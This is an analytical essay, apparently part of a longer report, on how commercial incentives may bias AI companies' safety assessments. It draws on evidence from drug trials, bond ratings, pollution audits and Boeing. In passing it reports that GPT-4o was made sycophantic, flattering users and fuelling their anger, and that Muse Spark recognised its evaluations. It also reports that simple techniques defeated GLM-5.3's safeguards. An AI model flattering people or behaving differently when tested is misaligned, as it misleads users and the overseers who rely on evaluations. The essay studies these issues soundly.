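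The signatories have as much at stake as Anthropic. Nvidia and Dell sell hardware that people use to run downloaded models. Microsoft and IBM rent out computing power. Replit, Box, ServiceNow and Perplexity build products on AI, so they gain if AI gets cheaper. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in start-ups that would otherwise pay the leading laboratories, and Mistral, Reflection and Arcee make open models themselves. Mozilla and the Linux Foundation have a less obvious commercial interest, but both exist to promote open technology.

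None of the signatories gave anything up by signing the letter. It calls for public investment in computing and data, which would help many of them, and for governments to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Meta signed while the weights of its best model were private. Signing didn't commit Meta to anything, although it published Muse Glimmer 17 days later.

Amodei's reply has to meet the same standard. He agreed that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He also rejected a ban on Chinese open models, saying it would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing to stop criminals. That statement went against Anthropic's commercial interest, though the company gave up little by making it.

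Two of the three measures he supports would help Anthropic's business. Keeping advanced chips out of China would hold back Chinese competitors, and action against large-scale distillation would make it harder for rivals to train on the outputs of Anthropic's models. The third, mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, would bind Anthropic too, so his support for it is better evidence of a safety motive. But open models would find the tests harder to pass, because they can't rely on filters running on the developer's servers as closed models can. That extra burden would fall on Anthropic's competitors, though the extra risk of open models might justify it.

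Anthropic's refusal to sign is hard to interpret because a company could refuse either because it worried about irreversible releases or because it was losing customers to cheap open models. OpenAI also sells closed models and did sign, so Anthropic's commercial position alone didn't compel it to refuse, but the two companies may have judged their interests differently.

### Anthropic tests a competitor's model

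Anthropic published its analysis of GLM-5.3 on September 29. GLM-5.3 was a cheaper competitor to Anthropic's models, so the company had an interest in making it look dangerous.

Z.ai announced in August that it would delay releasing the model's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it under controlled conditions, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also added systems to screen requests and trained the model to refuse malicious ones. A two-week delay is a real but small disadvantage in such a competitive market, and Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws.

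Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200. In another experiment, an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work for a day on a copy of a popular browser, with less than an hour of supervision. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

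A company's comparison deserves suspicion when it makes the company's own product look safer. But the central claim about GLM-5.3's abilities doesn't depend on Anthropic. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has no models to sell, had published its own assessment 12 days earlier and called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. Epoch AI's work on Firefox also supports the claim. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the previous version about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which is consistent with both models scoring zero in Anthropic's harder test.

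Anthropic's broader conclusion, that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, requires more judgement. It depends on how many attackers lacked an equally good tool and on how much defenders gain from the same model. Anthropic acknowledged the benefit to defenders but did not measure it. Readers therefore have more reason to consider the company's interests when assessing this conclusion.

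The public argument has often been about those interests instead. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) presents it as a dispute between Amodei and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models. Each man's company would profit if his side won, so comparing their interests doesn't show who is right.

### When the motive matters

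A company's commercial motive for making a claim doesn't make the claim false. Even if Anthropic published its GLM-5.3 tests purely to hurt a rival, the model would still be able to attack a browser. Likewise, concentrating AI in a few companies could still be dangerous even if Nvidia supports open weights purely to sell chips. Outsiders can test the first claim by running the model, and they can judge the second without knowing anything about Nvidia's finances.

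A company's motives matter when outsiders can't check its claims. The company chooses which tests to run, how much effort to put into them and which results to publish, and those choices can mislead readers even if everything it writes is true. A claim therefore deserves the most doubt when it serves the company's interest and rests on evidence that only the company has seen.

By that standard, Meta's October release needs the most additional evidence, because Meta benefited from publishing the model and its announcement left out the most important test. The restriction of Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a company acting on a safety concern at some cost to itself. Safety and commercial motives would both lead to the closed release of Muse Spark in April and to Anthropic's refusal to sign the letter, and neither company has published anything that distinguishes the two motives. Internal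 records of what each company expected to earn from the alternatives might do so, but outsiders don't have them.

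## How can a conflict of interest distort an assessment, and what do other industries show?

A conflict of interest can distort an assessment without anyone lying, because people who gain from one answer may favour it in most of the small choices they make in testing and reporting. The best measurements of this effect come from drug trials, pollution audits and credit ratings, and in all three, results tended to favour whoever was paying.

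### Shares, careers and deadlines

Staff at the leading American developers usually receive part of their pay in shares. A hypothetical assessor with $2 million of shares would lose $100,000 if postponing a launch cut the share price by 5%. The chance to sell makes this interest more short-term, because sellers need the price to hold up only until they sell. If a model causes harm two years after its launch, people who have already sold their shares lose nothing when the price falls. In October 2025 Reuters reported that current and former OpenAI staff had sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation.

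Anthropic's founders have committed to donate 80% of their wealth, and the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). These pledges reduce what the founders can keep, but a higher share price still means more money for causes they care about. People may also find it easier to justify a risky launch when the money goes to charity than when they keep it.

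Career prospects can influence an assessor as much as owning shares in the company. The managers who decide on promotions may want the launch and will remember who delayed it, but nobody can identify the attack that a delay prevented. Loyalty also influences assessors, even when nobody pressures them. After working beside a model's developers for a year, an assessor will probably believe their innocent explanation of a worrying result.

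Deadlines add to the pressure. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a company that has promised customers a model and reserved the computers to run it. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief sees a shortfall in the quarter's revenue. A fixed launch date also distorts the evidence. Testers with less time discover less of what a model can do, so the model looks safer than it is. If the company launches unless testers find a problem, cutting testing time makes a launch more likely. Running out of time would delay the launch if the company required positive evidence of safety instead.

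### Choosing the tests and the results to publish

Drug trials show how much the choice of test can determine the result. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another. In 90% of the company-sponsored trials, the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug. These results can't all be right. A sponsor can get a favourable result without inventing data, for example by giving the rival drug at a poorly chosen dose. An AI company has similar freedom when it chooses which models to compare with its own, which tools to give them and what score counts as dangerous.

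Control over what is published can distort an assessment even when every test is fair. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the results of 74 trials in the files of the US Food and Drug Administration with what medical journals published. The agency judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, journals left out 22, published 11 in a form that made the result look positive, and published three as failures. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared to have succeeded, while the agency judged 51% of all the trials positive.

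The researchers could discover this only because a regulator held the full set. Readers of a system card usually have no complete list of tests to compare it with. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes the company's own rules on publication, redactions and the selection of external reviewers. Redactions can keep useful details from attackers, but a company can also use them to hide an embarrassing result, and outsiders can't tell why a passage was removed.

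AI companies also face a form of self-review that drug companies do not, because a model may help to build the tests that its successor has to pass. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. The company warned that misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, could undermine that work.

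### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic made these disclosures in the prospectus for its stock market listing, which it filed on October 26, 2026 and amended on November 2. A prospectus is useful evidence because the company writing it wants to sell shares, but investors can sue if it hides a serious risk.

In its IPO filing, Anthropic describes a process that could cost it revenue. Before each release, a team analyses abilities that could help cyberattackers, and the findings may lead Anthropic to delay the model, restrict access or withhold it from general use. Anthropic also tells investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, so falling behind would hurt it. *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) quotes the company's warning that models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement"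 safety measures.

The amendment makes that conflict more immediate. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic added that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Meeting the definition could trigger extra safety rules. The amendment's figures also allow a rough estimate of what a pause would cost. Sharma suggests that boards model a 90-day delay before they approve any launch. Anthropic has about $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. If it paid these evenly over two decades, it would pay about $11 billion every 90 days, with or without a new model. The real schedule is probably less even.

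Anthropic could survive such a pause. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had $131 billion on hand, and its existing models would continue to earn money. The greater pressure is to keep growing. Quarterly revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion between the second and third quarters, and investors who paid for that growth would notice if a delayed model ended it.

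The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still have the final say on any delay, but Sharma reports that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on low marginal risk. This extra check is sensible because that argument is convenient for any company in a race.

The Trust is a body of trustees whom Anthropic describes as financially disinterested. It protects the board from impatient shareholders much better than it protects the public from the founders. According to Anthropic's *S-1/A-1*, the trustees hold shares that carry no economic rights but let them elect a majority of the board. The founders' company will have 50.1% of the votes on most other stockholder matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. To enforce the trust agreement, an outside investor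 would need to hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and throughout any lawsuit.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form in which directors balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide how to measure its public benefit. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, said the real test would come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

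Mowshowitz thought the October filing played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make sacrifices for safety, and inferred that the company would not slow down unless its competitors did too. A month later, however, Anthropic did delay something on its own. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that it put off pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A single price rise can't show what investors were thinking, but it means this delay was not the costly test Kreps had in mind. Delaying a model that doesn't exist yet is also easier than holding back a finished one that customers are waiting for.

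### Bias that nobody notices

Honest assessors at such a company could still produce biased assessments. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that most biased auditors do not know they are biased, and that they become so through a process the paper calls "moral seduction". An auditor examines ambiguous accounts for a client who wants a particular answer, and gives the client the benefit of the doubt on something small. The next year, the client goes slightly further. Rejecting the new accounts would mean admitting that last year's judgement was wrong, so the auditor accepts them too, without ever deciding to do anything improper.

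The evidence for this argument is mainly psychological research, some of it by the people who make the argument. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged the accounting in several ambiguous cases. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and others imagined working for an outside party. Those who imagined working for the company were on average 30% more likely to find that its accounts followed the rules, even though they had no actual client and nothing to gain.

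In another experiment, reported in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of people the same evidence from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist wanted $100,000. One of each pair played the motorcyclist and the other the defendant, and both could earn a bonus by accurately guessing what a judge had awarded. When people knew their role before reading the evidence, the motorcyclists' guesses were about $18,600 higher than the defendants', compared with about $6,900 higher when they learned their role afterwards. Most of the bias therefore arose while people were taking in the evidence, and the bonus did not remove it.

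An AI company's assessors know whose model they are testing before they see any results. Their evidence is at least as ambiguous as financial accounts. When a model scores just below a threshold, one reader will conclude that the model is safe and another that the test needed more effort. Threatening to punish dishonesty does little to reduce unconscious bias, because people who think they are being fair have no reason to change what they do.

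### Interests that exaggerate danger

The same psychology can make a model look more dangerous than it is. When Anthropic declared Claude Mythos Preview too risky for general release in April 2026, investors valued the company at around $380 billion, and it was reportedly preparing to go public. Nolan (2026) wrote in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that the stance "could pay off in the long run". The warning would have been good publicity even if the model's abilities had been ordinary.

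A company may also gain by exaggerating the danger of a competitor's model, or of a whole class of models, if regulators respond with rules that its rivals find harder to meet. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle coined the term "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people who support a rule on principle and people who profit from it. The term refers to two groups in the American South who supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. The Baptists objected to drinking, and the bootleggers wanted the legal shops closed. Sincere campaigners for AI safety can likewise end up supporting the same rules as companies that would profit from them.

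Individuals have such interests too. A safety researcher gets attention, a larger team and perhaps a better job for finding a serious danger, and has little to publish otherwise. Inside a company, these interests may partly offset the pressure to launch, but there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out.

### What a pass is worth

An invented example shows how bias damages the credibility of neutral assessors as well as biased ones. Suppose a neutral assessor and a biased one each assess 1,000 new models, of which 200 are dangerous. The neutral assessor passes 10% of the dangerous models and 90% of the safe ones. The biased assessor gives models the benefit of the doubt, and passes 40% of the dangerous ones and 98% of the safe ones. The table shows the results. The last row is the average of the two, for a reader who thinks each type of assessor equally likely.

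| Assessor | Dangerous models passed | Safe models passed | Chance that a passed model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 20 | 720 | 2.7% |
| Biased | 80 | 784 | 9.3% |
| Could be either | 50 | 752 | 6.2% |

A model passed by the biased assessor is more than three times as likely to be dangerous as one passed by the neutral assessor. But a reader who can't tell the assessors apart has to assume a 6.2% chance of danger for both. A hospital that accepts at most a 5% chance will therefore turn down a model that the neutral assessor has passed, although the true chance is only 2.7%.

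Strict assessment also puts the neutral assessor's employer at a disadvantage. The company holds back 80 safe models out of every 800, compared with 16 for its lax competitor, and gains no extra trust. George Akerlof described a similar problem in the used-car market in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Buyers who can't recognise a good car will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling them. An AI company that tests strictly may likewise conclude that the effort isn't worth it, unless it can prove its strictness to outsiders.

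A fail from a biased assessor is stronger evidence of danger than a fail from a neutral one. Of the models that the biased assessor fails, 88% are dangerous, compared with 69% for the neutral assessor, because the biased assessor needs stronger evidence to fail a model. Meta's finding that Muse Spark was "high risk" without safeguards is more believable because Meta had an interest in finding otherwise.

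A company that tests a rival's model and wants to find danger has the opposite bias. If it fails 98% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones, only 38% of the models it fails are dangerous. Its warnings are still informative, because 38% is nearly double the 20% that a reader would have assumed before the test. It would be a mistake to ignore them or to treat them as a neutral assessor's findings.

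### Who pays for drug trials and bond ratings

Medicine has the most evidence on how sponsors affect results. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If half of the other studies reported that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored ones would.

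Some of that gap may exist because companies choose to test products that are more likely to succeed, and the review can't fully separate the effect of those choices from that of biased methods. But choosing promising products doesn't as easily explain why the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies. Sponsored studies did no worse on the usual checks of method, and did better on blinding, which keeps patients or doctors from knowing who receives which treatment. An outsider who only checked whether each study followed good procedure would have missed the difference. A thorough and well-presented system card could pass a similar check and still be biased towards its publisher.

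Credit ratings provide something closer to an experiment. In 1974, Standard & Poor's (S&P) switched from charging investors for its corporate bond ratings to charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its competitor Moody's had already made the same change. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of nearly 800 bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Because both agencies rated the same bonds, a general change in the economy could not easily explain a change in the gap between their ratings.

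S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until 1974, when S&P began charging bond issuers instead of investors. Its ratings then rose, and the difference disappeared. The increase came in the bonds from which S&P had most to gain, which were those with higher expected fees or weaker credit. Issuers with weaker credit had more reason to want a better rating. The study shows that the source of the fee affected the rating, even at a firm whose business depended on its reputation for sound judgement. It doesn't establish which agency had been more accurate, since S&P might have been too harsh when investors paid.

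### Checking the auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that such bias can be reduced comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial at 473 factories, run with the state regulator. About half the factories, chosen at random, stayed under the old system.

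At the other factories they changed several things at once. They assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technical staff went back to some factories to repeat the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke. According to the repeat measurements, 59% did. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors wanted to please their clients while keeping the reports plausible. The reforms made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked under both systems during the trial reported more truthfully under the new one, so the audit system mattered more than the auditors' character.

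Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a moderate amount, presumably because they could no longer buy a clean report. The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. Paying auditors centrally might have achieved much less if nobody had repeated the measurements.

### Boeing had every reason to get it right

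Reputation and liability give companies a reason to assess their products accurately. A developer whose model causes a disaster may lose customers and face lawsuits, and one that exaggerates danger may be ignored the next time. These pressures probably prevent a good deal of carelessness, but they failed in the case of Boeing's 737 MAX, even though they were very strong.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers do part of its certification work. Boeing employees check designs on the agency's behalf while Boeing pays their salaries. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by a committee of the US House of Representatives, examined how this worked. The aircraft had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically based on a reading from one sensor at a time. False readings set off the software in two crashes,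 in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA. The company also wanted to avoid a requirement for simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if MAX pilots needed it. Describing the software as a minor addition therefore protected sales. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the responding employees who did certification work reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they complained.

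The crashes cost Boeing more than $20 billion, so fixing the software would have been in the company's own interest. But for managers trying to meet a schedule, a fix meant a certain delay, while a disaster was only a possibility. The case shows that even a huge penalty for a company may not deter the people making its daily decisions. It can't show how often delegated certification fails, and the FAA had delegated work for decades on aircraft that flew safely.

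Liability is likely to be even weaker for an AI catastrophe. Nolan reported in October that Anthropic had told investors the insurance industry as a whole might not have the capacity to cover one. Much of the harm could therefore go uncompensated. A company's reputation would also suffer only if someone traced the harm to its model, which is much harder than finding a crashed aircraft's flight recorder.

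### No smokestack to measure

The comparison with AI is weakest on verification, which was the greatest strength of the Gujarat reforms. An inspector could return to a factory, measure the smokestack's emissions and check the auditor's number. No similar measurement can check a judgement that a model is safe to release, because that judgement is a prediction about what unknown people will do with the model, including attacks so rare that years without one would prove little.

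Some parts of an AI assessment can be measured again, as a smokestack's emissions can. A second team with the same access can rerun a hacking test or count how often a model refuses dangerous requests, and can catch a developer who reported a false score. But the team can't measure whether a model that succeeds on eight of sixteen biological tasks would help a real attacker. The company has the most discretion when it judges how dangerous a score is, so repeating the measurements would leave much of the bias in place.

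An AI model can also behave differently during a test, as Apollo Research found when Muse Spark recognised its evaluations. Volkswagen's diesel engines contained software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution while they lasted. Independent researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Evaluators can't safely do the same for a model's most dangerous abilities, because that would mean observing them in real use.

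Researchers could detect bias in drug trials and bond ratings because they had hundreds of cases to compare, and bonds eventually default or get repaid. The leading AI companies release a few dozen models a year, each different from the last, and few of the feared catastrophes have a track record. The figures from other industries therefore can't serve as estimates for AI. They don't imply that AI assessors will be 1.27 times too favourable, or that a new payment system would remove 80% of their errors.

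These cases are a better guide to the direction of bias at AI companies than to its size. Gujarat's auditors and S&P were separate companies from the ones they judged, while an AI developer that assesses its own model is closer to Boeing. Its assessors also work with vaguer evidence than a pollution auditor who can measure emissions, and the experiments with auditors and lawsuits suggest that vague evidence makes it easier for people to reach the conclusion that suits them. Many AI researchers fear the technology they build, which polluters rarely do, and that may make some of their judgements more cautious. The strength of this effect is unknown because there is no measurement that would show it.

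## Have commercial pressures affected AI companies' own assessments?

Commercial pressure has weakened some AI companies' safety rules and probably influenced some launches, but there is little proof that it has changed assessors' conclusions about a particular model. The strongest evidence is companies' own admissions, since they rarely gain by making them. Published rules are nearly as strong, because anyone can compare the old and new wording. Studies of many developers show patterns but not motives, and outsiders can rarely check what staff tell reporters anonymously.

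### The GPT-4o update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its model more sycophantic. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the model is adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

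Before the launch, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Despite the testers' unease, it launched the update because of the users' response. It later called this "the wrong call" and began withdrawing the update on April 28.

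The user trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to win users' approval and then measured whether users approved. A flattering model was likely to do well. Satisfied users are also more likely to come back and pay. OpenAI didn't mention revenue in its account, and a non-profit developer using the same tests could have made the same mistake. Still, OpenAI gave more weight to a measure closely tied to sales than to the misgivings of experienced staff.

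OpenAI's safety tests with the power to block a launch had dealt mostly with malicious users. The company promised that problems such as deception and unreliability would also block launches, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". (An A/B test compares two versions of a product on real users.)

Anthropic made a smaller admission in October 2024, after the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It reported finishing one round of evaluations three days late and leaving basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts, out of some evaluations. A tester who allows only one attempt may badly underestimate what a patient attacker could get, because a model that solves a task in 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten.

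Anthropic judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, which it said would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. That reason is sensible, but the longer interval was also easier to comply with. Nothing in the admission suggests that financial pressure caused the lapses.

### Rules that depend on what rivals do

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it respond to a rival's poorly safeguarded release. "We may adjust our requirements", the company wrote in its announcement. OpenAI argued that a careless release elsewhere raises the risk for everyone and limits how much its own safeguards can reduce that risk.

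To use the clause, OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce what it is doing. It must also stay more protective than the other developer. The announcement is a useful check because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had lowered its requirements. The last condition is weaker, because if the other developer is reckless, OpenAI could meet it and still have inadequate safeguards.

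In May 2026, OpenAI called its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August, the company was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

Anthropic changed its rules more drastically. Its original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic still publicly committed not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that unconditional commitment. Under the current version, 3.4, which took effect on July 8, Anthropic's promises to delay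 depend on what its competitors are doing. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All relevant competitors have strong safety measures | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds them |
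| One competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close behind and careless | No promise to delay |

The policy has no entry for the last row, which follows from the other three. Yet Anthropic would lose the most business by pausing in this case. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the promises do not cover, and that it will often have to judge for itself which case applies.

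Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem, in which each company's caution achieves little unless the others are cautious too. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but acknowledges that this has not yet happened. Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in February: its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

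The collective action argument is partly persuasive, because a pause by one company may achieve little, and a conditional promise, unlike an unconditional one, gives rivals a reason to be careful. But any company that thinks it is more responsible than its rivals can use the same argument to keep going, and most companies probably think so. The argument also relies on Anthropic's judgement of its own value to the world, which Anthropic can hardly be neutral about.

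People disagree about whether Anthropic broke a promise by changing its Responsible Scaling Policy. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the policy had always allowed revisions if other developers did not make similar commitments, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A reader who replied on the forum LessWrong recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees had described the policy as binding. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause.

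Anthropic itself says that competition influenced the rule, whichever reading is right. This is better evidence of commercial pressure than the GPT-4o update, but it concerns what the company must do about a danger rather than how it measures one.

Anthropic has also twice revised its definition of automated AI research since February. Under the July revision, the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress steady. Anthropic said the threshold was meant to detect runaway acceleration and had proved hard to define. In November, Anthropic warned investors that it might soon cross the threshold under the revised definition, so the change did not make the threshold too high to reach soon, although revising a threshold as models approach it looks suspicious.

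### Late and missing system cards

A system card lets outsiders see some of the evidence behind a release, so it is most useful on the day the model comes out. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first model card about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety, according to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025). In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a model card in August.

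A company may publish a card late because it skipped tests, or only because staff had not finished writing up the results. Outsiders can still infer something about the company's priorities from the release date, because it was ready to take customers before it was ready to show its evidence. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 is reasonable if the model added no new ability, but OpenAI made that judgement itself, and without a card outsiders had little to check it against.

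### Comparisons across many developers

Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 evaluations published after release. The topics included bias, privacy, environmental impact and working conditions. Developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly, but could not find out where the training data came from or how much the training had cost.

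The study also included interviews with developers, who said that companies often gave disclosures about social impacts low priority unless the disclosures helped sell the product or satisfied a regulator. This is unusually direct evidence that commercial value affects what companies report, though they may treat risks from weapons and hacking differently.

Selective reporting is easier to measure on public leaderboards. On Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models. It found that a few companies had privately tested many versions of a model and could choose to publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

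Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if all the versions are equally good. If chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions will score about 20 points above its true level on average. The researchers also submitted two identical copies of one model, and the copies' scores differed by 17 points.

Chatbot Arena's operators disputed the findings and denied that a developer who submits more models is treating the others unfairly. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, so they also had an interest in the results. The leaderboard scores measure how popular a model is rather than how dangerous it is. A company that wanted a model to look safe would repeat a danger test and publish the lowest result. The study gives no evidence that any company has done this, but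 it shows companies choosing which scores to publish when a good score helped them.

The widest comparison is the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using a scale from 0 to 4.3. Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32, and no other company reached 1. The reviewers concluded that the top four had all weakened or cancelled earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. They also found that no company had tested its main model in a human uplift trial, which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model.

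The grades depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify their claims or easily distinguish poor safety practice from poor disclosure. Five of the nine companies answered its survey. The experts decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute published only average grades.

The institute is not neutral either, since it campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and says in its summary of the Index that it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. Another gives credit for completing the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers share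 the institute's concerns. It also quotes Mistral, which came last and objected that the method penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safeguards.

These interests are a good reason to treat small differences in grades with caution. They matter less for the finding about pause pledges, because readers can check it against the companies' documents. However, companies under more commercial pressure didn't consistently score lower. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have huge sales and face intense competition, scored highest. That may be because they have more staff to write safety documents, and the Index can't show how either company would have behaved under less pressure.

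### Anonymous accounts of rushed testing

In 2024 OpenAI staff reportedly had about a week for the main safety tests of GPT-4o. *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it ‘failed’ its first test* (Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski, 2024), in the Washington Post, relied mostly on anonymous sources, who said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to launch. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

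In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test new models, compared with months for GPT-4, released in 2023 (Criddle, 2025). The report was based on eight people familiar with the process. One former tester said that some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations faster and that it had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

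Both sides may be right. Automation can do in a day what once took a team weeks, so a shorter test isn't always worse. But automated tests mostly check for problems that somebody has already thought of. The GPT-4o update passed that kind of test a year later, and the people who noticed something wrong did so by talking to the model.

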